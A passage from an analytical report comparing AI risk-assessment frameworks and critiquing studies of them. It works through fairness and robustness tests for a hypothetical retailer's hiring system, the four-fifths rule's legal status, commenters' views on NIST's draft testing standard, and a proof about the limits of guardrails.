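Xia and colleagues compared frameworks by coding their contents. From a search in November 2022, they selected 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations, leaving out academic papers and documents without a reasonably concrete method. Their results are now dated, because at the time of the search the AI RMF was still a draft and ISO/IEC 42001 was a year from publication. AI Verify, then a few months old, was not among the 16.

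Three of the 16 frameworks gave general guidance. The other 13 set out procedures, all of which used some form of questionnaire. Xia and colleagues concluded that the results depended heavily on the opinions of the people who filled in the questionnaires, and called for more objective tools.

Research found that many frameworks did not make clear what an assessor needed at each step, what the step should produce and who should take part. For example, a framework might ask, "Are the data representative?" For a retailer's AI system, one assessor might compare a sample of the training data with the applications the retailer receives, while another might ask the developer and write down "yes". Both would have answered the question if the framework did not specify what evidence to use.

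Many frameworks listed questions without connecting them. When a list treats data and accuracy as separate items, a team can miss that a flaw in the test data undermines the accuracy figure. ALTAI's online version partly connected its questions, since some answers changed which questions came next.

Only five of the 16 frameworks specified measures for reducing risks. Seven included measures without much detail, and four had none. Only two considered the risks that remain after a measure is applied or that the measure itself creates. For example, a vendor that deletes applicants' ages from its files to prevent discrimination can no longer compare shortlisting rates by age.

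Later documents have filled some of these gaps. AI Verify's software takes defined inputs and produces defined outputs, and NIST's Generative AI Profile ties its actions to particular risks. Unconnected questions have been a more persistent problem, partly because an organisation can still choose items from the AI RMF or skip questions in ALTAI without seeing which others depend on them.

### Scores for security gaps

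In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) scored the AI RMF, ALTAI and the ICO's risk toolkit. Five researchers read the frameworks line by line and recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, for instance because an instruction was too vague. They rated each concern's probability and severity and sorted the concerns by root cause. Four experts reviewed a subset of the findings and kept only those that at least three of them agreed on.

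The study counted 136 concerns and calculated four measures:

- The Risk Severity Index is the average risk score, where each concern's score is its probability (1 to 5) multiplied by its severity (1 to 4).
- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of the total risk score that comes from one root cause. The published figures are averages over all the causes.
- The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the results.
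- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the share of concerns with a rating of high or extremely high.

| Document | Concerns | Risk severity | Root cause | Attack vector | Compliance-security gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 10.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 80.00% |

The precision of these figures is misleading. The shares of all the root causes must add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. Madhavan and colleagues sorted the concerns in the AI RMF and the ICO toolkit into four causes each, which gives 0.25, and those in ALTAI into three, which gives 0.33. ALTAI's score is higher only because it has fewer causes, though the researchers interpret it as a sign of concentrated weaknesses.

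The attack vector index has a similar flaw. The 28 concerns in ALTAI fall into groups of 19, 5 and 4. If the average risk score is about the same in each group, the index is simply the sum of the squared shares:

(19² + 5² + 4²) ÷ 28² = 402 ÷ 784 ≈ 0.51

The result matches the published value. The same calculation gives 0.29 for the AI RMF, with groups of 32, 20, 16 and 10 concerns, and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit, with groups of 11, 9, 8 and 2. The index therefore measures how unevenly the concerns are spread over the categories, and an uneven spread doesn't help an attacker. A document with one trivial concern would get the maximum score of 1, while a document with 1,000 serious concerns spread evenly over four categories would get 0.25.

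The compliance-security gap is the number of serious concerns divided by the total number of concerns the researchers found in a framework. The abstract presents it as the share of risks that a framework leaves "unaddressed", but the formula doesn't count the risks a framework does address. A document with only one concern would have a gap of 100% if that concern were serious.

The published percentages don't match the study's counts either. The text lists 49 high or extremely high concerns out of 78 for the AI RMF, which is 62.8%, not the published 69.23%. The counts give 60.7% for ALTAI and 63.3% for the ICO toolkit, so the percentages for the three documents are nearly equal. Part of the mismatch may come from two definitions of "high". The formula includes events that are likely and moderately harmful, which the study's risk matrix rates as medium.

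Other figures also conflict. The discussion gives the AI RMF a gap of 56.41%. It gives ALTAI a root cause score of 8.50 and an attack vector index of 4.23, although neither the score nor the index can exceed 1. A table of risk levels swaps the counts for ALTAI and the AI RMF.

The severity index is at least a meaningful average, but the three values are within 1.4 points of each other on a scale that goes up to 20, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of probability and harm. The raw counts are hard to compare because the study's results table refers to the AI RMF's Playbook, which is much longer than ALTAI and so gives auditors more text to object to.

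The individual findings are more useful than the scores. The researchers agreed well on where the concerns were, with a reliability of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They objected, for example, to "acceptable limits" in NIST's text, which lets each organisation set its own, and to "state-of-the-art" data protection in ALTAI. Such phrases are typical of level 1 and level 2 requirements. Madhavan and colleagues also rightly note that organisations use these documents as security guides, although their publishers wrote them for other purposes. The study supports the conclusion that following one of the three is not enough to secure a system, but it doesn't show which is weakest.

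### How many measures are technical

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 recommended mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them into four groups. The documents include NIST's Generative AI Profile, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a failed Californian bill.

| Group | Mitigations | Share |
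|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% |

In the study's classification, 101 of the 831 mitigations (12%) are technical. These include protecting a model against theft, training it to follow human intentions and filtering its output. More than 12% of the recommendations concern the AI system itself, however, because testing and auditing belongs to the operational group. Testing and auditing is the largest of the 23 subgroups, with 127 mitigations (15%), and 12 of the 13 documents include it.

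The two categories together make up 228 mitigations, or 27%, but not all of these are technical verification as defined here. Some are safeguards, such as filters and protection against theft, and the testing subgroup also includes audits of a company's procedures. Tests of the system make up at most 15%, unless the researchers filed some under other headings, which is possible because they acknowledge that the categories overlap.

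The totals also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. A document that splits red-teaming into six actions counts six times as much as one that describes it thoroughly in a single paragraph. NIST's Profile supplied 203 mitigations and a British government paper on frontier AI another 170, together 45% of the database. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't show how important a measure is or how many organisations have adopted it, and they did not assess whether the measures work.

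Their sample mainly concerns developers of the most capable models and does not include ISO/IEC 42001, ALTAI or the Canadian directive, but the result is consistent with the table of specification levels. The documents often recommend testing, but they can do so without specifying how to do it. Saeri and colleagues found that even "red teaming" refers to different activities, done by different people, in different documents.

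### What organisations do in practice

None of these comparisons shows how organisations test their systems. For example, a vendor that follows ALTAI might test its product every month on thousands of applications from each customer, although ALTAI doesn't require it, while a vendor that uses AI Verify might run the software only once, on office-job data. A comparison of the documents would still make the second vendor appear to follow the stricter framework.

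The same uncertainty affects methods for assessing risk. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods from research and regulation. One method, for use in finance, ties the requirements of the EU's AI Act to measurable indicators of sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. Others come from safety-critical industries. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The review concludes that current approaches are often theoretical or specific to one field, and lack thorough empirical validation across different kinds of organisation.

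That conclusion is plausible, but the review summarises the literature in prose and doesn't score the methods or report how many have been trialled. Some of its details also need checking against the original documents. For instance, it lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in the Canadian questionnaire, but the current version has 65 and 41.

To validate a risk assessment method, researchers could apply it to 100 systems before deployment and record faults and complaints over the following year. If the systems rated high-risk had no more faults or complaints than the others, the method would be of little use, however complete its list of questions. The researchers would also have to account for precautions taken in response to high ratings, since these can prevent the predicted harm.

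Surveys of AI use don't show what tests organisations run. In one cited by Saeri and colleagues, for example, the measure is the share of organisations using AI in at least one part of their business, which rose from 20% in 2017 to 80% in 2024. Singapore's assurance pilot examines testing more closely, but only among volunteers.

A survey that only asked companies whether they test their AI systems would have the same weakness as ALTAI's question about red-teaming. Researchers would have to ask when the last test was, which data it used, what it found and whether the company changed or withdrew the system as a result. They would also need to check some answers against test reports and find out about the companies that did not reply, since those that test least have the most reason not to respond.

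## What does it take to turn one requirement into a test result?

Under NIST's Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and documents the results, but an engineer can't start testing until somebody chooses the groups to compare, the fairness metric, the data, the number of cases and the threshold. The general frameworks leave these choices to the organisation, although AI Verify's software helps with the metric.

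Suppose the retailer makes the following choices for its job-application system. All the figures for the retailer are invented.

| Choice | The retailer's decision | Another defensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men and women | Age groups, ethnic groups, or women over 50 |
| Measure | Ratio of shortlisting rates | Share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist |
| Data | Last year's applications for all jobs | Applications for each type of job separately |
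| Number of cases | 200 per group | 1,600 per group |
| Threshold | A ratio of at least 0.80 | No statistically significant difference |

The retailer can compare men and women only because its form has a question about sex. Comparing more groups would reveal more problems but also produce more false alarms. If engineers ran ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

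### The fairness test

The engineers draw 200 men and 200 women at random from last year's applicants and run the current version of the system on their applications. It shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%). The ratio of the rates is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, and the difference is 9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is:

0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 200) = 0.09 ± 0.085

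The true difference is therefore probably between about 0.5 and 17.5 points. Hardly anyone would notice a difference of 0.5 points, but a difference of 17.5 points would mean men were about twice as likely as women to reach the shortlist. To narrow the margin of error to three points either way, the retailer would need about 1,600 applicants in each group.

None of the AI frameworks sets a threshold for this result, so the retailer borrows one from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies adopted. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (disadvantage to a group). The highest group's rate here is 30%, so the system needed to shortlist at least 24% of the women, or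 48, and it fails because it shortlisted only 42.

The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so it would not apply to the earlier comparison of older and younger applicants, which had a ratio of 0.79 (27.5 ÷ 35).

A ratio below 0.80 is not conclusive, even for sex. The agencies may disregard it if the gap rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and they may act on a higher ratio if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. The retailer's gap is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off on one standard test but not on another. A chi-squared test without a continuity correction gives a p-value of 0.039, which means that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the system shortlisted men and women at the same true rate. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.051.

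The ratio alone is no more reliable with samples of this size. If the system shortlisted both sexes at a true rate of 25%, two samples of 200 would still produce a ratio below 0.80 about one time in five. If the true rates were 30% and 22.5%, a ratio of 0.75, the samples would produce a ratio of 0.80 or higher about one time in three. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an older statistical study, also concludes that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags practices that do not discriminate.

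The retailer also treats the 80% figure as a pass mark, whereas under the guidelines it marks the point at which an employer has to produce evidence that its procedure is valid, for instance data showing that high-ranked applicants do better at the job. With such evidence, the employer may keep using a procedure that has adverse impact. The guidelines also start from the whole selection process for a job. If the retailer then hired 20 of the 60 shortlisted men and 20 of the 42 shortlisted women, the final hiring rates would both be 10%, and the agencies would not usually expect it to examine the shortlisting step separately.

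Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, describe how courts use such tests in retrospect, to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers use them in advance as a target for the model. The vendor could reach the target by removing eight men from the shortlist or by adding six women picked at random, since 48 women would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80. Neither change would explain why the system ranked women lower.

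### The status of the four-fifths rule

The guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pressures employers to take race into account. The opinion also objects to the burden of validation. By its count, an employer has to document 34 "essential" items for one type of validation study, whereas Measure 2.11 is a single sentence.

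The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for unequal effects, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. But federal agencies have begun to act on it. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

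The EEOC planned to issue its own final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths rule seems to remain in the federal regulations.

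Rescission would take away the agreed method employers use to defend a hiring tool with unequal effects. Applicants could still sue over such a tool under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and states could still enforce their own laws. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, warned that rescission without a replacement would leave organisations with no federal guidance on rigorous selection. That gap is real, although SIOP's members have an interest in keeping the requirement because they do this kind of work for a living.

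EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers might assess adverse impact in AI selection tools. The government has already removed its guidance on AI in hiring, but the guidelines' definition of a selection procedure is still broad enough to cover AI screening, according to National Law Review.

The retailer can keep 0.80 as its own threshold whatever happens to the rule. It would then have to justify its choice of that number, as it would for any other threshold under the AI frameworks.

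### How another measure reverses the verdict

The vendor disputes the result and proposes a different measure, equal opportunity, which compares only qualified applicants. It is one of the two conditions of equalized odds. The retailer's recruiters read all 400 applications without seeing the system's decisions and record whom they consider qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 72 | 48 |
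| Qualified and shortlisted | 54 (75%) | 36 (75%) |
| Not qualified | 128 | 152 |
| Not qualified but shortlisted | 6 (4.7%) | 6 (3.9%) |

The shortlist that failed the four-fifths test passes when the test is whether qualified women have the same chance of being shortlisted as qualified men.

This pass is weak evidence because, with only 72 and 48 qualified applicants, the true gap could be as large as 16 points in either direction. The result also depends on the recruiters' judgment. If they wrongly rated 12 qualified women as unqualified, and the system had also rejected those women, the women's rate would be 36 of 60, or 60%, and the system would fail again.

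The choice of data can also reverse the test result, even if the retailer keeps its original measure. Suppose the engineers split the same 400 applications by job type.

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 45 of 100 (45%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Shop and warehouse | 15 of 100 (15%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

The ratio is now 1.00 for each type of job. The overall gap arises because 80% of the women, but only half of the men, applied for shop and warehouse jobs, where the system shortlists far fewer people. Since the guidelines apply to the selection process for a job, comparing men and women within each type of job is a better way to test whether the system treats them differently.

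This doesn't rule out a fault in the system, though. The retailer still has to find out why the shortlisting rate for shop and warehouse jobs is so low. If there are simply many applicants for few vacancies, the system may be working properly. If it marks down short applications typed on a phone, as the recruiters suspected, the fault affects everyone who applies for those jobs, and most of them are women.

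The retailer could file any of these analyses under Measure 2.11. To stop the vendor from picking one that passes, the retailer can set the groups, measure, data, sample size and threshold in writing before anyone runs the system, and have the vendor report every analysis it carries out.

### The robustness test

Robustness to rewording matters because two people with the same experience may describe it differently. Proving this robustness mathematically is not feasible for free text, so the retailer has to test a sample.

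An editor rewrites 300 applications in shorter, plainer language without changing any facts. A second person checks that each new version contains the same qualifications, because accidentally omitting one, such as a driving licence, could itself change the decision. The engineers run the original and reworded versions through the same release of the product. The decision changes for 18 of the 300 applications, or 6%. The 95% interval is about 3.8% to 9.3%, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small percentages better than the simpler normal approximation.

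A system built on a language model can give different outputs for identical text, so the engineers also need to measure how often decisions change without any edits. They resubmit the original applications, and 6 of the 300 decisions change. About two of the six percentage points may therefore come from this instability rather than from rewording. The instability is also a fault, but the vendor would fix it differently.

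Of the 18 applicants whose result changed, 14 lost their place on the shortlist and 4 gained one. If rewording moved borderline applicants up or down at random, and equal numbers started just above and just below the cutoff, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The longer style probably improves an applicant's chance of being shortlisted. The system originally shortlisted only 75 of the 300 applicants, so the 14 who dropped out are 19% of that group. The vendor could correctly report that 6% of all applicants' results changed, and an applicants' group could correctly report that 19% of shortlisted applicants lost their place.

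### Whether 6% is acceptable, and who decides

The change rate has no natural limit, but the retailer can judge it by the number of outcomes it affects and by how consistent its recruiters are. If the retailer receives 10,000 applications a year, a rate of 6% means that about 600 outcomes depend on wording, with a plausible range of roughly 380 to 930. To measure the recruiters' consistency, it could give them the original and reworded applications some weeks apart. The system would be more consistent than the recruiters if they changed their minds about 10% of the applications, but it would make hiring more arbitrary if they changed their minds about only 1%.

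Suppose the retailer had set a limit of 5% in advance. The estimate of 6% is above the limit, but the interval includes 5%, so the test does not show whether the true rate is above or below it. The retailer therefore needs a rule for doubtful results. It could require the whole interval to lie below 5%, which would allow the vendor no more than 7 changes in 300. Or it could reject the system only if the whole interval lies above 5%, in which case it would keep this one. A small sample makes the stricter rule harder to pass, which gives the vendor a reason to test more applications, whereas under the looser rule the vendor benefits from testing fewer.

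Under NIST's framework, the retailer's executives would set the limit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certified organisation would set it. If that is the vendor, the retailer can influence the limit only through the contract. In Canada, the deputy head's approval at Level III covers the whole system, not a particular error rate.

Applicants suffer most of the harm from an unstable ranking, but they do not set the limit under any of these frameworks. The retailer can set it better than the vendor, because it knows how many good applicants it can accept losing and has to answer their complaints. But the retailer also saves money by reading fewer applications, which is a reason to write the limit down before it sees the results.

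### What each framework would accept as a record

The retailer and the vendor now have two results, a ratio of 0.70 and a change rate of 6%. This is roughly what they would have to show under each framework.

| Framework | Record of the fairness test | Record of the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | A documented evaluation under Measure 2.11 | Part of the evidence for validity under Measure 2.5, with its limits |
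| ISO/IEC 42001 | A test plan and results, if the organisation has made fairness an objective | A test plan and results, if the organisation has made robustness a release criterion |
| ALTAI | A "yes" to the question about quantitative analysis or metrics | A "yes" to the question about verification and validation methods |
| Canada | A documented process for testing for unintended bias, and published answers | Evidence for the peer reviewers, from Level II |
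| AI Verify | The software's own charts of differences between groups | A document in support of a process check, since the software does not reword text |
| Frontier frameworks | None | None |

Nearly all these records would be equally acceptable whether the ratio was 0.30 or 1.00. The exceptions are Measure 2.5 and any release criterion under ISO/IEC 42001, where a bad result can count against the organisation, though the organisation sets the standard it has to meet.

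A buyer who wants to judge the system, and not just the paperwork, needs a fuller record:

- the version of the system and the date of the test
- how the engineers chose the applications, and for which jobs
- the groups, the measure and the threshold, with the date on which the retailer fixed them
- the raw counts and the interval
- any other analyses that the engineers ran
- the name of the person who accepted or rejected the result, and the reasons

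The raw counts are the most valuable item because they take up one line and let a reader redo the arithmetic. A reader can calculate the ratio, the difference and both significance tests from "60 of 200 and 42 of 200", but not from "the system meets our fairness standard".

### Sorting the evidence by type and target

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect general requirements to tests by listing the steps in between. It groups the Act's obligations for high-risk systems under 11 headings. Seven are the ALTAI requirements, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these into 48 smaller requirements and attaches 66 verification activities, drawn from standards, an auditors' manual and research papers.

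They then sort each activity in two ways. Its type is either a control, meaning a check on processes, documents or safeguards, or a test, meaning an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves. Its target is the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product, and an activity can have more than one target. These are the activities closest to the retailer's problem:

| Activity | Type | Target | In the job-application system |
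|---|---|---|---|
| Bias detection in datasets | Test | Data, processes | Count how many training applications came from women and from warehouse applicants |
| Sampling strategies | Control | Data, processes | Check how the vendor selected those applications |
| Fairness metrics across protected groups | Test | Data, model, processes | Compare 60 of 200 with 42 of 200 |
| Participatory design | Control | Final product, processes | Find out whether recruiters and applicants took part in design and testing |
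| Stress testing | Test | Processes | Submit extreme cases, such as a two-line application |
| Red-teaming | Test | Processes, final product | Try to raise a ranking with hidden text |
| Performance, robustness and validation evidence | Test | Final product | File the 18 changes in 300, with the method |

The scheme helps find gaps in testing. The retailer has tested the finished product but not the training data, so it would see an empty row for data and know to ask the vendor where the past applications came from. The scheme would also stop the vendor from presenting controls as if they were measurements.

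It does less to specify the tests themselves. Only 13 of the 66 activities (about 20%) are tests, and one of those checks that the organisation encrypts its data. Several of the others only check that somebody else has done a test. For fairness, the assessor should "verify that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups". Both the failing ratio of 0.70 and the passing equal-opportunity result would satisfy this. Buscemi and colleagues do not name a metric, a sample size or a threshold for this activity, so it is at level 2, like Measure 2.11.

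The rewording test fits best under robustness evidence, where the references include the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, though it has no obvious place in the list. Plain rewording isn't an attack, so it doesn't belong under red-teaming, and it is too ordinary to count as a stress test. The targets are also debatable, because fairness metrics apply to the data, the model and processes but not to the final product, where applicants experience unfairness. A vendor could test its model alone and miss a gap that appears only once the retailer connects the product to its application form.

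Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The robustness entries include simulated heavy traffic and synthetic attacks. For fairness, the developers balanced the types of attack in the data. This is sensible engineering but has nothing to do with protected groups, and the fairness metrics do not appear in the example. The case study lists what evidence to collect, such as detection rates and performance under noise, but reports no values. It shows that engineers can fill in the scheme for a real product, but not that two assessors would fill it in the same way or reach the same verdict.

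This limitation is partly deliberate, because Buscemi and colleagues want a common structure that regulators and industries can extend with their own metrics. A recruitment body could add the ratio, the sample size and the treatment of doubtful results to the row on fairness metrics, and the retailer could then take its test directly from that row.

### An outside assessor with a fixed procedure

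*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another approach, in which someone who did not build the system evaluates it with a set of tools. The researchers call this assurance rather than an audit. In their usage, an audit is punitive and looks mainly at results after deployment, whereas assurance covers both the results and the process behind them, can happen at any stage, and ends with recommendations for improvement.

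Their prototype has four parts:

- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the life cycle
- interview questions for each kind of stakeholder, from managers and developers to users and affected communities
- a maturity matrix, which the assessor uses to compare the process and its results with good practice
- a template for the final report

The interviews would probably have helped the retailer most, because the recruiters could have told an assessor about the short warehouse applications missing from the vendor's test data.

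The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One tags business documents for further processing at a large private company, and the other helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts who work, or have worked extensively, in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, that people can use it in different organisations, and that it identifies problems specific to a system. The trials also showed that assessors need some freedom to adapt the procedure, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

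The evidence supports the modest conclusion that the procedure is not tied to a single kind of organisation, because the two systems differ a good deal. But the research team designed the procedure and carried out both assessments, so the assessments don't show whether other people could use it. The six experts judged how usable and effective it seemed, but they did not use it to look for faults in a system.

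The researchers define effectiveness as how far one can show that using an approach causes the desired effect, such as diagnosing a problem. Two applications without a comparison cannot show that, and the researchers call for larger and longer studies. A direct trial would give the same system to two groups of outside assessors, only one of which has the prototype. If the system had known faults, such as the low shortlisting rate for short applications and the sensitivity to wording, the researchers could count how many each group found and how many false alarms it raised. They could also check whether assessors with the same maturity matrix gave the system the same rating, which a buyer would need to know before comparing reports on rival products.

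## Why do the frameworks leave test methods open, and should they?

The general frameworks left the retailer to choose nearly every detail of its fairness test. The fullest defence of that approach is in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (July 2025), which outlines a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### NIST's reasons

NIST considers the methods for testing AI too unsettled to standardise. International committees often take years to agree on a standard, and companies then use it for years, so a method that looks good today could be obsolete before most vendors have adopted it.

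Systems and their uses also vary widely. One organisation tests a product to decide whether it is ready to sell, another to show that it conforms to a standard, and another to find out whether it suits a particular job. Complex systems have more combinations of parts and situations than it is practical to test. If the retailer wanted to cover six types of job, four age groups, three languages and two ways of applying, it would have 144 combinations, and testing each with 200 applications would require 28,800 applications. Under NIST's approach, the organisation has to decide which combinations matter most.

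Some goals are hard to measure. NIST expects that testing may never fully settle heavily debated questions, such as some about ethical behaviour. An organisation can measure other goals only by narrowing them. A retailer that wants to treat applicants with respect could count how many receive a reply within five days. Any two people would get the same count, but it would include insulting rejections sent on time. NIST describes this as a trade-off, because a narrower concept can make results more reliable but capture less of what the organisation cares about.

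The outline also notes that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". A standard that required it would therefore rule out most products built on a language model.

For these reasons, NIST would put specific methods in an appendix rather than the main text, even in a standard about testing. The appendix would be a "necessarily incomplete" catalogue of what each method needs, what it produces and where it works poorly. A vendor could follow the standard using any method in the catalogue, or none of them.

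NIST invited comments on the outline until September 2025 and planned to turn it into a full draft. Even though the testing standard leaves out the methods, NIST's project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still lists it as a "draft outline". Its companion, on documentation for AI models and datasets, reached a first public draft that month. NIST does not explain the difference there.

### What commenters wanted

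Industry groups praised the open approach and then asked for more detail. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed a framework that does not mandate "prescriptive TEVV methods". In the same letter, it recommended moving adversarial testing from the appendix to the main text as a core step for high-risk systems. It also proposed a library of mathematically defined metrics, arguing that it is "insufficient" to state that a model should be robust or fair. Organisations would still pick their own metrics from the library, so two vendors' results would be comparable only if they picked the same ones.

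The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the largest American business lobby, also wanted adversarial testing to be central, along with continuous monitoring and a common scale for the severity of faults. All eight of its recommendations appear in TechNet's letter of the same day, some in nearly the same words, so the letters are weak evidence that the two groups agreed independently. The Chamber left out the metrics library, the proposal that would most expose its members' products to comparison.

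The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit supported by developers of advanced AI, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models. It contrasted them with a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are narrow enough that specifying tests is fairly straightforward. With a general-purpose model, testers first have to work out which abilities to look for. This is a real difference, but the Forum also recommended basing the guidance on its own reports, which document its members' practices. Those companies could meet a standard written that way by doing roughly what they already do.

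Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, commended NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods but wanted firmer rules on test quality, including accepted thresholds for validity and reliability. In *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025), the American College of Radiology criticised NIST's outline for including too little on monitoring after deployment. The college runs a registry that monitors AI in radiology, so it has relevant experience and a stake in what NIST decides.

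The sharpest criticism came from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations. In its *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025), the coalition asked NIST to mandate tests for bias and disparate impact by race, gender, disability and age. It also wanted developers and deployers held accountable for failures, and warned that the standard could otherwise become "simply a checkbox exercise". But the letter names no metric, sample size or threshold, so a standard that adopted its wording would be at level 2 for fairness.

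None of these six commenters asked NIST to set a value that an AI system must reach.

### What open methods cost

Suppose the vendor reports 92% agreement with recruiters on office jobs, and a rival reports 85% on warehouse jobs. The retailer cannot tell which product is better. If both vendors had to test their products on the same 300 warehouse job applications, the first might score 74% and the rival 84%, and the retailer could easily choose between them.

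Leaving test methods open also puts careful vendors at a disadvantage. A vendor that tests its system on difficult applications will report a lower score than one that uses easy ones, and buyers who see only the scores will prefer the second vendor. The first vendor then has a commercial reason to make its next test easier.

If a company wrote its own test procedure, an auditor can check whether the company followed it but, like a buyer, has no outside method to compare it with. If the framework named a method, the auditor could record specific departures from it, such as testing 200 applicants when the method calls for 1,600. The auditor would also need access to the system to repeat the test. Fryc (2025), in *Comments for NIST’s “Zero Draft” on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, asked NIST to define how much access auditors should have.

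Naming a test method also creates problems. A vendor that knows its product will be tested on spelling errors may prepare it for those and neglect hidden text. Public test questions also leak. Hugging Face cites an analysis in which systems could retrieve about 3% of benchmark questions directly from public sources, and performance fell by 15% when researchers removed the leak. The 15% fall presumably applies only to the affected questions, since 3% of the questions can change an overall score by at most three percentage points. Leaked answers could still account for a gap of one or two points between rival products.

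### Which parts of a test go out of date

NIST's argument about speed applies to some parts of a test much more than to others.

| Part of the test | How it ages |
|---|---|
| The calculation, such as an F1 score or a ratio of shortlisting rates | Hardly at all |
| The report, with raw counts, the system version and the source of the data | Hardly at all |
| The test data | Quickly, once developers can train on them |
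| The attacks that a red team tries | Quickly, as attackers invent new ones |
| The acceptance threshold | When the use or the law changes |

A framework could require the same calculations and the same minimum report from everyone without much risk of becoming obsolete. NIST's own outline supports this, since it describes supervised machine learning as relatively mature, with "well-established" test methods. If the vendor trained its model on past decisions by recruiters, its product uses supervised learning. The outline also lists facts that readers of any test report need, such as what the evaluators could not measure and how uncertain the results are.

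The argument that uses differ is more convincing for thresholds, but it supports setting a threshold for each use, not letting each vendor set its own. The retailer and its rivals hire for similar jobs and could agree on a minimum.

Frameworks can justify leaving out tests for properties that nobody can measure well, but difficulty of measurement is no reason to leave out the rest. Even if engineers cannot calculate whether a hiring shortlist is just, they can count how many women are on it.

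### NIST's proof about guardrails

A fixed test looks less adequate for security than for any other property. Vassilev's proof about the limits of guardrails appeared in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. NIST announced it on 9 June 2026 and presented it as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates.

The main theorem concerns an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker C is a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev shows that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

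C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker can never confirm that statement, whatever proof it receives. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for some of them.
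3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program is short, because the only part that grows with n is the number n itself. Writing down one million takes about 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program has fewer than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just accepted. The search therefore never succeeds.

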